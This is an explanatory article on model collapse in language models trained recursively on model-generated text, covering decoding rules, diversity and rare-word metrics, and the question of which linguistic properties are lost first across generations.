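# Which Properties of Language Disappear First When Models Train on Model-Generated Text

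## Training language models on model-generated text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and can write by choosing words according to those probabilities. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, much of it from the internet, and part of that text now comes from earlier models. *Recursive training* is the extreme case, in which each model in a series trains on text that the previous model produced. A *generation* is one round of the series, in which researchers train a model and then sample text from it to train the next. Text from a model is *synthetic text*. Over several generations, some words and constructions become scarce or disappear, others spread, and the models lose information about the original human writing. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called that loss *model collapse* in their *Nature* article *AI models collapse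 when trained on recursively generated data*. Much of the research since then has examined how bad the damage is and how to prevent it. Far fewer studies examine which properties of language disappear early, which survive and which increase.

### How a language model writes

Models work on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

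P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to give a higher probability to the token that comes next at each point in the training text. *Pretraining* is the long initial stage, which starts from random weights and uses a large general corpus. *Fine-tuning* continues from pretrained weights on a smaller body of text. Many recursive experiments use only fine-tuning, because pretraining a new model for every generation takes far more compute.

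A language model uses a decoding rule to pick each token from its probabilities. Suppose that after "She looked out of the" a model gives "window" a probability of 0.60, "door" 0.32 and "porthole" 0.08. Pure sampling draws at random with these probabilities, so it picks "porthole" 8 times in 100 on average. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here "window", so it never picks "porthole".

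*Temperature* lies between the two. The program divides the model's raw scores by a number t before converting them to probabilities, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling. At t = 1 nothing changes. At t = 0.5, "porthole" drops from 8% to 1.4%. A temperature of zero is the same as greedy decoding, and an infinite one makes every token equally likely, as *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) points out. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced *nucleus sampling*, which keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen p and discards the rest. With p = 0.9, "porthole" is discarded because "window" and "door" already reach 0.92. (Top-k sampling, a cruder method, keeps a fixed number of tokens.) A low temperature thins out the *tail*, the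 many items that each occur rarely, and nucleus sampling removes part of it, so rare items can be lost before any model trains on the generated text.

Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a model with more than 750 million weights, the opening of a story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable one, kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Pure sampling produced gibberish about cattle and television reporters. The researchers traced the gibberish to tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. Settings that exclude these tokens make synthetic text readable, but they also remove rare words from it.

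*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. A perplexity of 34 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely tokens. Low perplexity on human writing means that the model still predicts that writing well, but low perplexity on the model's own output may only mean that the output has become monotonous.

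### One round of recursive training

Dongxin Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, describe their loop in enough detail to serve as a pattern. They used two models with 7 billion weights each, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and 50,000 passages of human text as a starting corpus. Each of ten generations then ran like this:

1. The current model continues 50,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, at temperature 0.8 with nucleus sampling at 0.95.
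2. A filter may remove part of the output. In the plain version everything stays.
3. The researchers fine-tune a model on this synthetic text for three passes. That gives the next model in the series.
4. They measure the properties of interest on the synthetic text, and return to step 1 with the new model.

The original passages are not reused as training text. Yangze Liu and Zhongyi Han (2026) ran a similar loop in *Break Step*, using models of 1 to 4 billion weights, where "only text crosses generations." A word that is missing from one sample by chance can therefore return only if something outside the text supplies it, which depends on the experiment's design.

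### Choices that separate the experiments

Recursive training experiments differ in what they do with old data. Under *replace*, each generation trains only on the newest synthetic text; under *accumulate*, it trains on that text plus all earlier data, including the original corpus. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two by pretraining models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose from generation to generation with replacement but stayed level or fell with accumulation. Models still got worse, though more slowly, when a fully synthetic set grew to the same size as the accumulated one, so size alone does not explain the difference. The results are limited evidence about human language because even the original data were synthetic: GPT-3.5 and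 GPT-4 wrote TinyStories in deliberately childish English, with few rare words to lose.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, consider replacement unrealistic because people don't delete the internet's existing data after training a model. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, grant that real collections would keep the original data, and use replacement to study the most extreme changes. That seems reasonable, as long as readers don't treat the speed of the loss as a forecast. Briesch and colleagues also tested gentler schemes, including one that replaces a tenth of the data each generation and one in which the data set keeps growing.

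Another choice is whether to keep adding *fresh human text*, which is human writing that earlier generations have not used. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, writes its share of each training corpus as f, so f = 0 is the fully synthetic case. Retaining part of the original corpus is different from adding fresh text, since it can protect only what that corpus already held. Even at f = 0, some human text can enter through the prompts, because a model that continues the opening of a human-written paragraph is given human vocabulary in every generation. Le prevented this in the main language-model experiment by sampling without a prompt.

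Experiments also differ in which weights each generation starts from. Under *restart*, every generation fine-tunes the same original pretrained model. Dongxin Guo and colleagues chose this design to separate damage passed on through the text from drift in the weights. Under *inherit*, each generation continues from the previous one's weights. Ming Liu's *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (2026) used this design on five models with between 124 million and 2.8 billion weights. The original pretrained weights encode a great deal of human text, including rare words, and every restarted generation begins with them intact. In Le's test on research abstracts, restarted models stopped losing ground on rare words, while inheriting models continued to lose it. Models that start each time from random weights, as in the TinyStories experiment, have no pretraining to draw on. Schaeffer and colleagues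 knew of no frontier model up to 2025 whose developers had continued from a predecessor's weights in this way.

Decoding matters too, including details that seem minor. Yangze Liu and Han found that reusing one random seed for every prompt and every generation can determine whether a model repeats itself within three generations.

| Experiment | Model size (weights) | Weights at the start of each generation | Human text in later training | Decoding |
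|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | 125 million | restart | none, or 10% of the original | beam search |
| Briesch and colleagues | 10.6 million | random | none to a large share | temperature 0.8 |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | 9–125 million | random | none (starting corpus itself synthetic) | temperature 0.3 or 1.0 |
| Dongxin Guo and colleagues | 7 billion | restart | none | temperature 0.8, nucleus 0.95 |
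| Ming Liu | 124 million–2.8 billion | inherit | none | temperature 0.9, nucleus 0.95, top-k 50 |
| Le (language-model runs) | 125 million | restart or inherit | 0–50% fresh | temperature 1.0 |
| Yangze Liu and Han | 1–4 billion | restart | none | temperature 1.0, nucleus 0.95 |

### Where the term "model collapse" comes from

Shumailov and colleagues used the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint, which was followed by a *Nature* article in July 2024. They define it as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In *early* collapse, the model begins to lose information about the tail of the distribution. In *late* collapse, it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance, so that its outputs are nearly alike. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses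 the term "total collapse" for the extreme case in which the model puts all its probability on a single token.

They attribute the process to three kinds of error that compound over the generations. The main one is statistical. A finite sample misses some of what the model could have produced, especially improbable items. The second comes from the limits of the model class. For example, a single bell curve cannot represent data with two humps, however much data it is fitted to. The third comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best weights even when good ones exist. Only the statistical error shrinks toward zero as samples grow.

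In the simplest mathematical case, with a finite list of items and models that fit their training data perfectly, sampling error alone causes collapse. An item missing from one generation's sample never returns, so after enough generations only one item is left. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this proof but dispute its relevance. They calculate that, in the same case, the expected number of generations before total collapse grows in proportion to the sample size times the entropy (roughly, the variety) of the starting distribution. For web-scale text, that would allow trillions of generations. But their calculation is about total collapse, and rare items disappear long before then.

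Shumailov and colleagues used OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, and wikitext2, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, which they cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The model predicted the 64 tokens after each block using five-way beam search, and these predictions formed a synthetic corpus as large as the original. The next model trained on that corpus, and the process continued through generation 9, in five separate runs. Human text therefore entered every generation as prompts. Each round of training started from an already trained model, and for later generations the researchers chose the starting model that did best on the original task. They say this choice may understate the collapse.

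Before any fine-tuning the model had a perplexity of 115 on Wikipedia text, and fine-tuning on the real corpus brought it to 34. Training on synthetic text instead cost between 20 and 28 points. So the later models still learned part of the task, but did it clearly worse. When 10% of the original data, drawn at random, went into every generation, the decline was minor. (That condition also ran for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the comparison is not perfectly clean.)

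More and more of the outputs were sequences to which the original model would have assigned high probability, but a small and growing share were sequences it would almost never have produced. One prompt about medieval church towers shows both changes. Generation 0 continued with revival architecture, and generation 1 with St. Peter's Basilica, which it placed in both Rome and Buenos Aires. Generation 5 produced a list of languages, and generation 9 a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Penalizing repeated text in another version of the experiment made the models worse, doubling perplexity compared with the original.

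Schaeffer and colleagues object that the language results reported in the 2023 preprint do not match its own definitions. Perplexity rose, then fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. On their reading, this shows only that strange new sequences appeared, not that the tail vanished or that different kinds of text merged. Le reran the setting with pure sampling and no human prompts, and perplexity on human text still rose from 47 to 102 in ten generations, so the decline in performance is not an artefact of beam search or of the original setup's prompts.

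### Getting worse, and losing what?

Perplexity is an average over all tokens, so it may rise only slightly when a model becomes much worse at predicting rare words. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 34 on human text, and rare words make up 1% of the tokens. If the model's probability for each of these words falls to about a seventh of what it was, perplexity rises only to about 34.7. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish population risk, the expected error over all real data, from tail risk, the expected error on improbable data alone. In 28 papers they counted eight definitions of model collapse, some about overall error and some about the shape of the distribution, so a series of models can collapse under one definition but not another. They consider a catastrophic rise in overall error unlikely but expect real tail data to be lost in practice. They say it is unclear how much will be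 lost, or how quickly.

Quality can even rise while variety falls. Briesch and colleagues trained a model with 10.6 million weights on logical expressions that evaluate to true, such as "not (True and False)". They chose these because a computer can check them without any judgment about style. With full replacement, correctness dropped by about 20% in the first synthetic sample, then recovered, and by generation 6 every expression in the sample was true. By generation 39 the model was producing only one expression. The expressions grew more similar to one another from early on, but the number of different ones held steady until about generation 10, so counting only unique outputs would have dated the loss much too late.

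Natural language has many properties, and they need not change together. In Ming Liu's series with GPT-2 (124 million weights), perplexity on the model's own text fell by 68%, from 41.2 to 13.1, which by itself looks like steady improvement. Over the same generations, question marks became 92% rarer and passives 56% rarer, while connectives such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled. Dongxin Guo and colleagues argue that statistical accounts describe the mechanics of collapse well but give little insight into which linguistic properties it affects, and in what order. Perplexity cannot show that order because it gives one number for the whole text. Finding the order requires counting words, constructions and facts separately across the same series of models.

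## Measuring variety and rare items in text

The common measures of variety respond to different things, and some respond more to the length of a text than to its language. Three invented sentences show how most of them work:

- The dog chased the cat.
- The dog chased the heron.
- The cat watched the dog.

They contain 15 words, counting repeats, and six different ones. "The" occurs six times, "dog" three times, "chased" and "cat" twice each, and "heron" and "watched" once each.

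### Words and sequences of words

The *type-token ratio* divides the number of different words (types) by the number of running words (tokens, which here are whole words and not a model's word pieces):

type-token ratio = types / tokens = 6 / 15 = 0.40

The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. It falls when a text of the same length uses fewer different words. Researchers first used it to study children's vocabularies. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Yanzhu Guo and colleagues (2023) applied it to news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories written by six generations of OPT-350m, a model with 350 million weights. The ratio does not depend on which words a text uses or how sentences combine them, so it can rise while sentence structures are disappearing, as it did in Ming Liu's experiments.

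*Distinct-n* is the same ratio for sequences of n words. The example has twelve two-word sequences, counted within sentences, and seven of them are different:

distinct-2 = 7 / 12 = 0.58

For three-word sequences the value is 7/9, or 0.78. Distinct-n falls when a text repeats stock phrases made of ordinary words, which hardly affect the type-token ratio. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) compared eight million words of human text with eight million words from various models, and found the phrase "one of the most" 870 times in the human text and 2,787 times in the model text. But incoherent text can score as diverse, because a random jumble of words also contains many different sequences.

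The *share of words occurring once* is 2/6, or 33%, in the example ("heron" and "watched"). Linguists call such words hapax legomena. They include rare words from the tail, but also spelling mistakes and invented words, which usually occur once too. Lai, Randhawa and Sheridan (2023), in *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora*, gave GPT-Neo models the first five words of each of 500,000 medical abstracts and let them write the rest. In the human abstracts, 52% of the different words occurred only once. In the text from the smallest model, with 125 million weights, 81% did, and many of those were not recognizable words. That model used more than twice as many different words as the human abstracts, in slightly less text. With 2.7 billion weights, the share was still 75%. A rise in this measure can therefore mean that a model is making more errors.

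*Self-BLEU* measures how far the sentences of a sample overlap. BLEU is a score from machine translation that compares the word sequences in one sentence with those in a set of reference sentences. Self-BLEU scores each sentence against all the others and averages the results. For sequences of up to two words, and sentences of equal length, the score of one sentence is:

BLEU-2 = √(share of its words found in the others × share of its two-word sequences found in the others)

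"The dog chased the heron" shares four of its five words and three of its four two-word sequences with the other sentences, so it scores √(0.80 × 0.75) = 0.77. "The dog chased the cat" scores the maximum of 1, even though no other sentence is identical to it, because "the dog chased the" appears in the second sentence and "the cat" appears in the third. The third sentence scores 0.63, and the average of the three scores is 0.80. Yanzhu Guo and colleagues report 1 minus self-BLEU, so that a higher number means more variety. Here that number is 0.20.

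Self-BLEU detects sentences that reuse the same word sequences, but it measures vocabulary poorly. In the news task, the first model's summaries overlapped slightly less than the human ones (74.6 against 73.3 on a 100-point scale, where higher means more varied), even though their type-token ratio had already dropped from 7.4% to 6.0%. Self-BLEU also depends on sample size, because each added sentence is another chance of a match.

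*Shannon entropy* measures how evenly a text spreads its running words over its vocabulary. If p is the share of running words that a given word makes up, then:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The example text has an entropy of 2.29 bits. Six equally frequent words would give 2.58, and the shortfall comes mostly from "the", which makes up 40% of the text. Entropy falls when a few words make up a larger share of a text, even if the number of different words stays the same. But it weights each word by its frequency, so rare words contribute little.

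Entropy of single words also does not measure word order. Researchers can calculate entropy for longer sequences, but Lippi, Montemurro and colleagues (2018), in *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts*, point out that the amount of text needed grows exponentially with sequence length. They used compression instead, since predictable text compresses well. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compared existing scores on English text and found that fast compression programs capture much the same information as slow comparisons of word sequences. It recommends reporting compression ratios, repetition of long sequences and self-BLEU together, because they correlate only weakly with one another.

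### Why the texts must be equally long

The first example sentence alone has a type-token ratio of 4/5, or 0.80. Adding the second sentence brings it down to 5/10, or 0.50, and adding the third to 0.40. The vocabulary grew at each step while the ratio halved. The reason is that common words keep returning and new ones arrive more and more slowly. Heaps' law describes this growth. In a text of N running words, the number of different words is roughly

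V = k × N^β

where k and β are constants for the kind of text and β is below 1. Dividing by N gives a type-token ratio of k × N^(β−1), which must fall as N grows. Lai and colleagues estimated β at 0.64 for the human medical abstracts. At that rate, making a text ten times longer cuts its type-token ratio by more than half without any change in the writing. Massaro's corpora show the size of the effect. An excerpt of 31,000 words from *The Education of Henry Adams* has a ratio of 0.15, and the eight-million-word human corpus has 0.015, although its vocabulary is 26 times larger.

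Distinct-n also depends on text length. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) drew sets of 2,000 sentences at different lengths, some from an artificial distribution and some from film subtitles, and the score dropped sharply with length in both. A model can therefore improve its score just by writing shorter answers, and a change in decoding settings can easily shorten them.

To limit differences in length, Yanzhu Guo and colleagues cut each text to a maximum of 20, 50 or 150 words, depending on the task. The lengths still differed slightly, with the shortened news summaries growing from an average of 18.2 words in generation 1 to 19.7 in generation 6. If the type-token ratio fell with length as fast as it did in the medical abstracts, this growth would lower it by about 3%. It fell by 39%, so length explains very little of the decline. One drawback of cutting is that the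 measurement excludes whatever usually comes late in a document.

Corrected formulas reduce the dependence on length. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025), which notes that Shannon entropy depends on length as well, uses two of them:

corrected type-token ratio = types / √(2 × tokens)

Maas = (log tokens − log types) / (log tokens)²

A lower Maas value means more variety. As the example grows from one sentence to three, the corrected ratio falls only from 1.26 to 1.10. It still depends on text length, because dividing by a square root fully corrects for length only when β is 0.5. With β at 0.64, longer texts score somewhat too high. *GenTREC* (2025) describes another measure, MTLD, which is calculated by reading through a text until the type-token ratio falls below a threshold, then restarting the count. Texts with more variety have longer stretches between restarts.

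The result also depends on whether a researcher calculates the ratio within each document or across a whole corpus. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 rewrite documents from eight human collections. The rewritten documents had higher type-token ratios individually but used a narrower range of rare words across each corpus. Shorter length partly explains the higher ratios in some collections, such as financial forum posts, which the model shortened from 133 words to about 106. But the ratio also rose in a web-search collection whose documents stayed at about 58 words. A model can avoid repeating words within a paragraph while drawing on the same limited vocabulary in every paragraph.

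### Looking at the tail directly

Entropy, like perplexity, may change very little when rare words are lost. Suppose 1,000 equally rare words together make up 1% of a text, and the entropy of the other 99%, taken alone, is 10 bits. The entropy of the whole text is then 10.08 bits. If all 1,000 words disappear and the other words fill the gap in proportion, entropy falls to 10.00 bits, a drop of less than 1%. If the surviving words also become slightly more even in frequency, entropy can rise despite the loss of the rare words.

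Errors can hide a loss even more completely. If a later generation wrote the three example sentences again but with "herron" for "heron" and "wotched" for "watched", the type-token ratio, distinct-n, self-BLEU, entropy and the share of words occurring once would all stay exactly the same, because none of them depends on which words a text contains.

*Rare-word coverage* does depend on it. The researcher makes a list of the less frequent words in the human text and checks how many still occur in a later corpus:

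coverage = rare words still present / rare words on the list

If every word except "the" and "dog" counts as rare in the example, the list has four words. The misspelled version still contains "chased" and "cat", so its coverage is 2/4, or 0.50. Le counts every word outside the 1,000 most frequent as rare and divides coverage by its value for generation 0, so that every series starts at 1.

Coverage detects only complete disappearance, so a word that drops from 50 occurrences to one still counts as present. A longer corpus will contain more of the listed words, so corpora must again be the same size. Coverage also describes the whole training corpus, which may include human text. In Le's experiments on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, when 30% of each corpus was fresh human text, that part alone supplied 0.40 of the starting coverage. High coverage does not guarantee good text. When Le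 selected sentences rich in rare words for training a simple word-sequence model, coverage after twelve generations was 0.56 instead of 0.20, but perplexity on human text grew 12-fold instead of 8-fold because the selected sentences also contained errors.

A *prediction error for rare words* tests the model itself. The researcher gives the model human sentences that it has not seen and records the probability it assigns to each rare word where that word actually occurs. The error is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, in units called nats. Le subtracts the error of a comparison model from a series trained only on fresh human text:

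excess error = −ln P(word, recursive model) + ln P(word, comparison model)

If the comparison model gives "heron" a probability of 0.010 after "The dog chased the", and the recursively trained model gives it 0.004, the excess error is 0.92 nats. If the probability of "dog" after "The" falls only from 0.050 to 0.045, the excess is 0.11 nats. Averaging separately over rare and frequent words shows whether the excess is larger for rare words. In Le's runs on research abstracts, with a 125-million-weight model restarted each generation and 30% fresh text, the excess was 0.48 nats for rare words and 0.21 for frequent ones. As a geometric average, the recursively trained model gave rare words about 62% of the probability that the comparison model did, and frequent words about 81%.

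This measure can detect a decline long before any word disappears, and misspellings in the model's output cannot inflate it. But it covers only prediction, so it can miss a model that gives "heron" a reasonable probability in a sentence that calls for it but hardly ever writes such a sentence.

### Sentence structure and meaning

To compare grammar independently of vocabulary, Yanzhu Guo and colleagues introduced a measure of *syntactic diversity* based on dependency trees. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on: in "The dog chased the cat", "the" depends on "dog", and "dog" depends on "chased". A program called a parser builds a tree for every sentence, and a Weisfeiler-Lehman graph kernel turns the trees into lists of numbers that can be compared. It works as follows, if the starting labels are parts of speech:

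1. Label every word in the tree, for example "noun" or "verb".
2. Extend each label with the labels of the words linked to it, so that "noun" becomes "noun linked to an article and a verb".
3. Repeat step 2 if wanted. Yanzhu Guo and colleagues used two rounds.
4. Count how often each label, old and new, occurs in the tree.

The distance between two sentences is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists of counts. The similarity is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. Syntactic diversity is the average distance over all pairs of sentences. The three example sentences have identical trees, so their syntactic diversity is zero regardless of their words. One round of relabelling gives a distance of 0.13 between "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat slept".

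The measure detects a general drift towards the same few sentence patterns, but it does not show which patterns have disappeared, and rare constructions barely affect it. If 1% of sentences contain a cleft such as "it was Ann who left", only about 2% of sentence pairs include one, so clefts can vanish with almost no change in the average. A high score is also not necessarily good. Abstracts from the third generation scored 4.94 out of 100, above the 4.52 for human abstracts, before the score fell to 4.10 by the sixth generation. Parser mistakes on garbled sentences can make text appear more varied than it is.

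*Semantic diversity* is measured in the same way, but by comparing meaning instead of grammar. A model called Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together. Semantic diversity is the average cosine distance between pairs of sentences. Yanzhu Guo and colleagues calculated it using five random samples of 2,000 sentences. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but if the example sentences had the two-number embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), the distances between pairs would be 0.2, 1.0 and 0.4, and the average would be 0.53.

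A fall in this average means the model is writing about fewer kinds of things. The average misses small but important changes, since a sentence that gives the wrong city for someone's birthplace lies very close to one that gives the right city. It also covers each sentence separately, so it doesn't measure how well sentences connect. Yanzhu Guo and colleagues found that their models' output stayed diverse in meaning while its sentences connected less and less well.

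### Zipf's law and a disputed exponent

In most long texts, a word's frequency depends on its rank in a simple way. If r is the rank (1 for the most frequent word, 2 for the next) and C is a constant, then Zipf's law states that

f(r) = C / r^α

with the exponent α close to 1. At exactly 1, the second most frequent word occurs half as often as the first, and the tenth a tenth as often. Plotted with logarithms on both axes, this is a straight line with slope −α. As Lippi and colleagues note, shuffling all the words of a text leaves the line unchanged, so it describes vocabulary and nothing else.

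Dongxin Guo and colleagues found that α fell from 1.07 to 0.82 over their ten generations of LLaMA-2. A lower exponent makes the line flatter, so common words are less dominant and rare words relatively more frequent, but they call the fall distributional narrowing and treat it as a sign of tail loss. The table shows what the two exponents imply for a text that follows Zipf's law exactly, first with 1,000 words and then with the vocabularies that Guo and colleagues counted.

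| | Exponent 1.07 (start) | Exponent 0.82 (generation 10) |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed vocabulary** | 1,000 words | 1,000 words |
| Share of the most frequent word | 17% | 7% |
| Share of the rarer half of the vocabulary | 7% | 16% |
| **Vocabulary as counted** | 28,412 words | 14,209 words |
| Share of the most frequent word | 13% | 4% |
| Entropy | 9.4 bits | 11.7 bits |

With a fixed vocabulary, the change broadens the word distribution. Even when half the vocabulary disappears, the exponents imply that the frequencies of the remaining words even out enough to raise entropy. The vocabulary count is better evidence of tail loss in this experiment, as long as the samples had the same number of running words. It halved for LLaMA-2 and fell nearly as far, to 15,347, for Mistral.

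The temperature results also seem inconsistent with the usual meaning of the exponent. Lower temperatures favour probable words, which should make the line steeper. A temperature of 0.5 applied directly to a Zipf distribution would double α. But at generation 10, Dongxin Guo and colleagues report a lower exponent at temperature 0.5 (0.74) than at 1.0 (0.89). They may have fitted a different curve, the number of words that reach a given frequency, and the exponent of that curve is 1/α. A fall from 1.07 to 0.82 on that curve would mean that Zipf's α rose from 0.93 to 1.22, which would indicate narrowing and agree with the expected effect of temperature. This is only a guess, and it conflicts with the paper's own formula, which defines the exponent on the rank curve.

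In comparisons of human and model text that involve no recursive training, the text with the smaller vocabulary also has the steeper line. Massaro's human corpus had 122,758 different words and a slope of −1.59, while the equally long model corpus had 46,260 and a slope of −1.97. Part of the difference in vocabulary may come from the range of prompts given to the models. The gap in slope depends on the fitting method. Leaving out words that occur once shrinks it from 0.38 to 0.19, and a formula with an extra parameter gives nearly equal exponents, 0.35 and 0.34.

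A single exponent can also mask two opposite changes. Huang and colleagues fitted one slope to the 2,000 most frequent words and another to the rest. In the web-search collection, rewriting by Llama 3 lowered the exponent for common words from 0.89 to 0.85 and raised the exponent for the others from 1.65 to 1.77. Common words became more even in frequency, while the frequencies of the others fell more steeply with rank. The exponent for less common words rose in all nine comparisons, one of which used answers that ChatGPT had written from scratch, and the exponent for common words fell in eight. The pattern held at three temperatures. Similar exponents therefore do not prove that vocabularies are similar, even when the exponents are as close as in *LLM-Generated Natural Language Meets Scaling Laws* (2024), where those for human and model texts differed by less than 0.03.

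An exponent can support a claim of tail loss only if it is reported with the number of running words, the number of different words at that length and the range of ranks used in the fit. Preferably, common and rare words also have separate slopes. But these figures don't show whether the lowest-ranked words are surviving rare words or new errors. Telling them apart requires checking them against the original word list, as rare-word coverage does.

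## What it means for a property to disappear first

Each measure produces one number per generation. To say which property disappears first, a researcher has to compare these series, and the result depends on what "first" means. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a similar problem with the word "collapse". In one experiment with image models, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed after looking at the same graph because they required error to grow without limit.

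"First" has at least four meanings. Suppose that researchers count passives, questions and the word "porthole" in equally long samples and get these (invented) results:

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passives | 1,000 | 850 | 800 | 780 | 770 |
| Questions | 200 | 190 | 170 | 100 | 40 |
| "Porthole" | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Passives are the first to fall *detectably*. A count of 1,000 typically varies by about 30 through chance, so a loss of 150 stands out, while a loss of 10 questions does not. Questions have the *largest relative fall* by generation 3, at 50%, although passives had the larger one at generation 2. Passives *fall fastest* if researchers count lost occurrences per generation (150 in the first step), but questions do if they compare percentages. Both comparisons exclude "porthole", whose counts are too small for a meaningful rate. "Porthole" is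 the first to *reach zero*.

### Thresholds, rates and zeros

Whether a fall is detectable depends on where the researcher sets the threshold. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) ran five series on TinyStories and tracked perplexity on held-out text and the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of examples. The main threshold for entropy was half its starting value, which it crossed at a median of generation 4. The main threshold for perplexity was five times its lowest value so far, with no later recovery, and it crossed that at a median of generation 6.

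These thresholds are not equally strict, and changing them changes the gap between entropy and perplexity. Zhang also reports a series for GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on Wikipedia text. Under the same rules, entropy crosses its threshold at generation 4 and perplexity at generation 7. If perplexity only had to double, both would cross at generation 4. If a 10% change were enough for both, entropy would cross at generation 1 and perplexity at generation 4.

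Ming Liu measures the rate of loss by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each feature's frequency over the generations. The slope gives an average percentage loss per generation, and it depends less on the last sample than a comparison of endpoints does. But a steady decline and a sudden late one can have the same slope, and the method fails when a count reaches zero, because zero has no logarithm.

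Whether a word or construction disappears completely depends mostly on how rare it is. If a word is expected to occur m times in a sample, the chance that it is missing is about e^(−m), which is 5% for a word expected three times and less than one in 20,000 for a word expected ten times. In the simple word-sequence models of *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), rare words and phrases disappear first. The share of text that each generation replaces determines how quickly they disappear, but not the final outcome. A common construction can lose nine tenths of its occurrences and still be far from zero. Absence from one sample doesn't prove that a word is gone, since the model may still give it a small probability and produce it next time.

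### Human text or the first model's output as the baseline

The first model in a series normally trains on human text, so any difference between its output and human writing comes from imperfect learning and the decoding rule, not from recursive training. Comparing later models' output with the first model's output, rather than with human text, excludes this initial difference.

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, report both absolute scores and scores relative to generation 0, the output of a model fine-tuned once on human text. They fine-tuned models of 1 to 1.7 billion weights on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs over 20 generations, adding varying amounts of fresh human text. Data sets with more diverse human text tended to keep higher absolute scores throughout. To isolate the effect of recursion, the researchers divided each final score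 by the generation 0 score. By this relative measure, one of the two Reddit data sets lost both quality and diversity, while the other showed only small losses.

Generation numbers differ between studies. Ming Liu's generation 0 is the output of a released model before any fine-tuning, so even "the first model's output" can mean different things.

Another possible baseline is a parallel series of models trained on human text for the same number of generations. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses one for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, models with 160 million and about 2 billion weights. By generation 5, the models trained on synthetic text had a perplexity on human text that was 2.13 times that of the parallel series for Pythia and 1.46 times for Gemma. The Gemma models trained on human text kept improving, so comparing only with the first model would have understated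 the harm from synthetic text.

### Words first or syntax first

The choice of baseline reverses the order of loss in the main study of linguistic diversity under recursive training. Yanzhu Guo and colleagues used OPT-350M because they expected the 125-million-weight version to produce too much noise. Their design was restart with full replacement, over six generations. They repeated the series for three tasks:

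- summarizing a news article, with the whole article as the prompt;
- completing the abstract of a computational linguistics paper from its title and first sentence;
- writing a story from a short prompt posted on Reddit.

The story results are below, with all scores out of 100. Generation 1 is the output of the model trained on human stories.

| Stories | Human text | Generation 1 | Generation 6 | Human to 1 | 1 to 6 | Human to 6 |
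|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 2.23 | 0.84 | 0.61 | −62% | −27% | −73% |
| Distinct-3 | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 | −37% | −13% | −45% |
| 1 − self-BLEU | 67.0 | 61.6 | 60.3 | −8% | −2% | −10% |
| Syntactic diversity | 4.84 | 4.23 | 1.96 | −13% | −54% | −60% |
| Semantic diversity | 43.7 | 41.4 | 42.5 | −5% | +3% | −3% |

Which property disappears first depends on the baseline. Between human text and generation 1, lexical diversity falls more than syntactic diversity, with the type-token ratio down 62% and syntactic diversity down 13%. Between generations 1 and 6 the order reverses, with syntactic diversity down 54% and the type-token ratio down 27%. Both baselines are legitimate. The first measures what a corpus loses when synthetic text first replaces human text, and the second measures what it loses in further rounds.

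The order also depends on how researchers measure vocabulary. Over the whole series, the type-token ratio falls more than syntactic diversity, and distinct-3 falls less. Distinct-3 falls more at first, but by generation 4 syntactic diversity has fallen 48% and distinct-3 has fallen 42%. A third measure, 1 minus self-BLEU, falls less than syntactic diversity from the start.

Syntactic diversity declines at a faster rate than the type-token ratio. A line fitted to the logarithms of each measure from generation 1 onward gives a loss of about 14% per generation for syntactic diversity and 6% for the type-token ratio. The decline in the type-token ratio also slows, from 14% in the first step after generation 1 to about 3% in the last two, while syntactic diversity still loses 8% in its slowest step.

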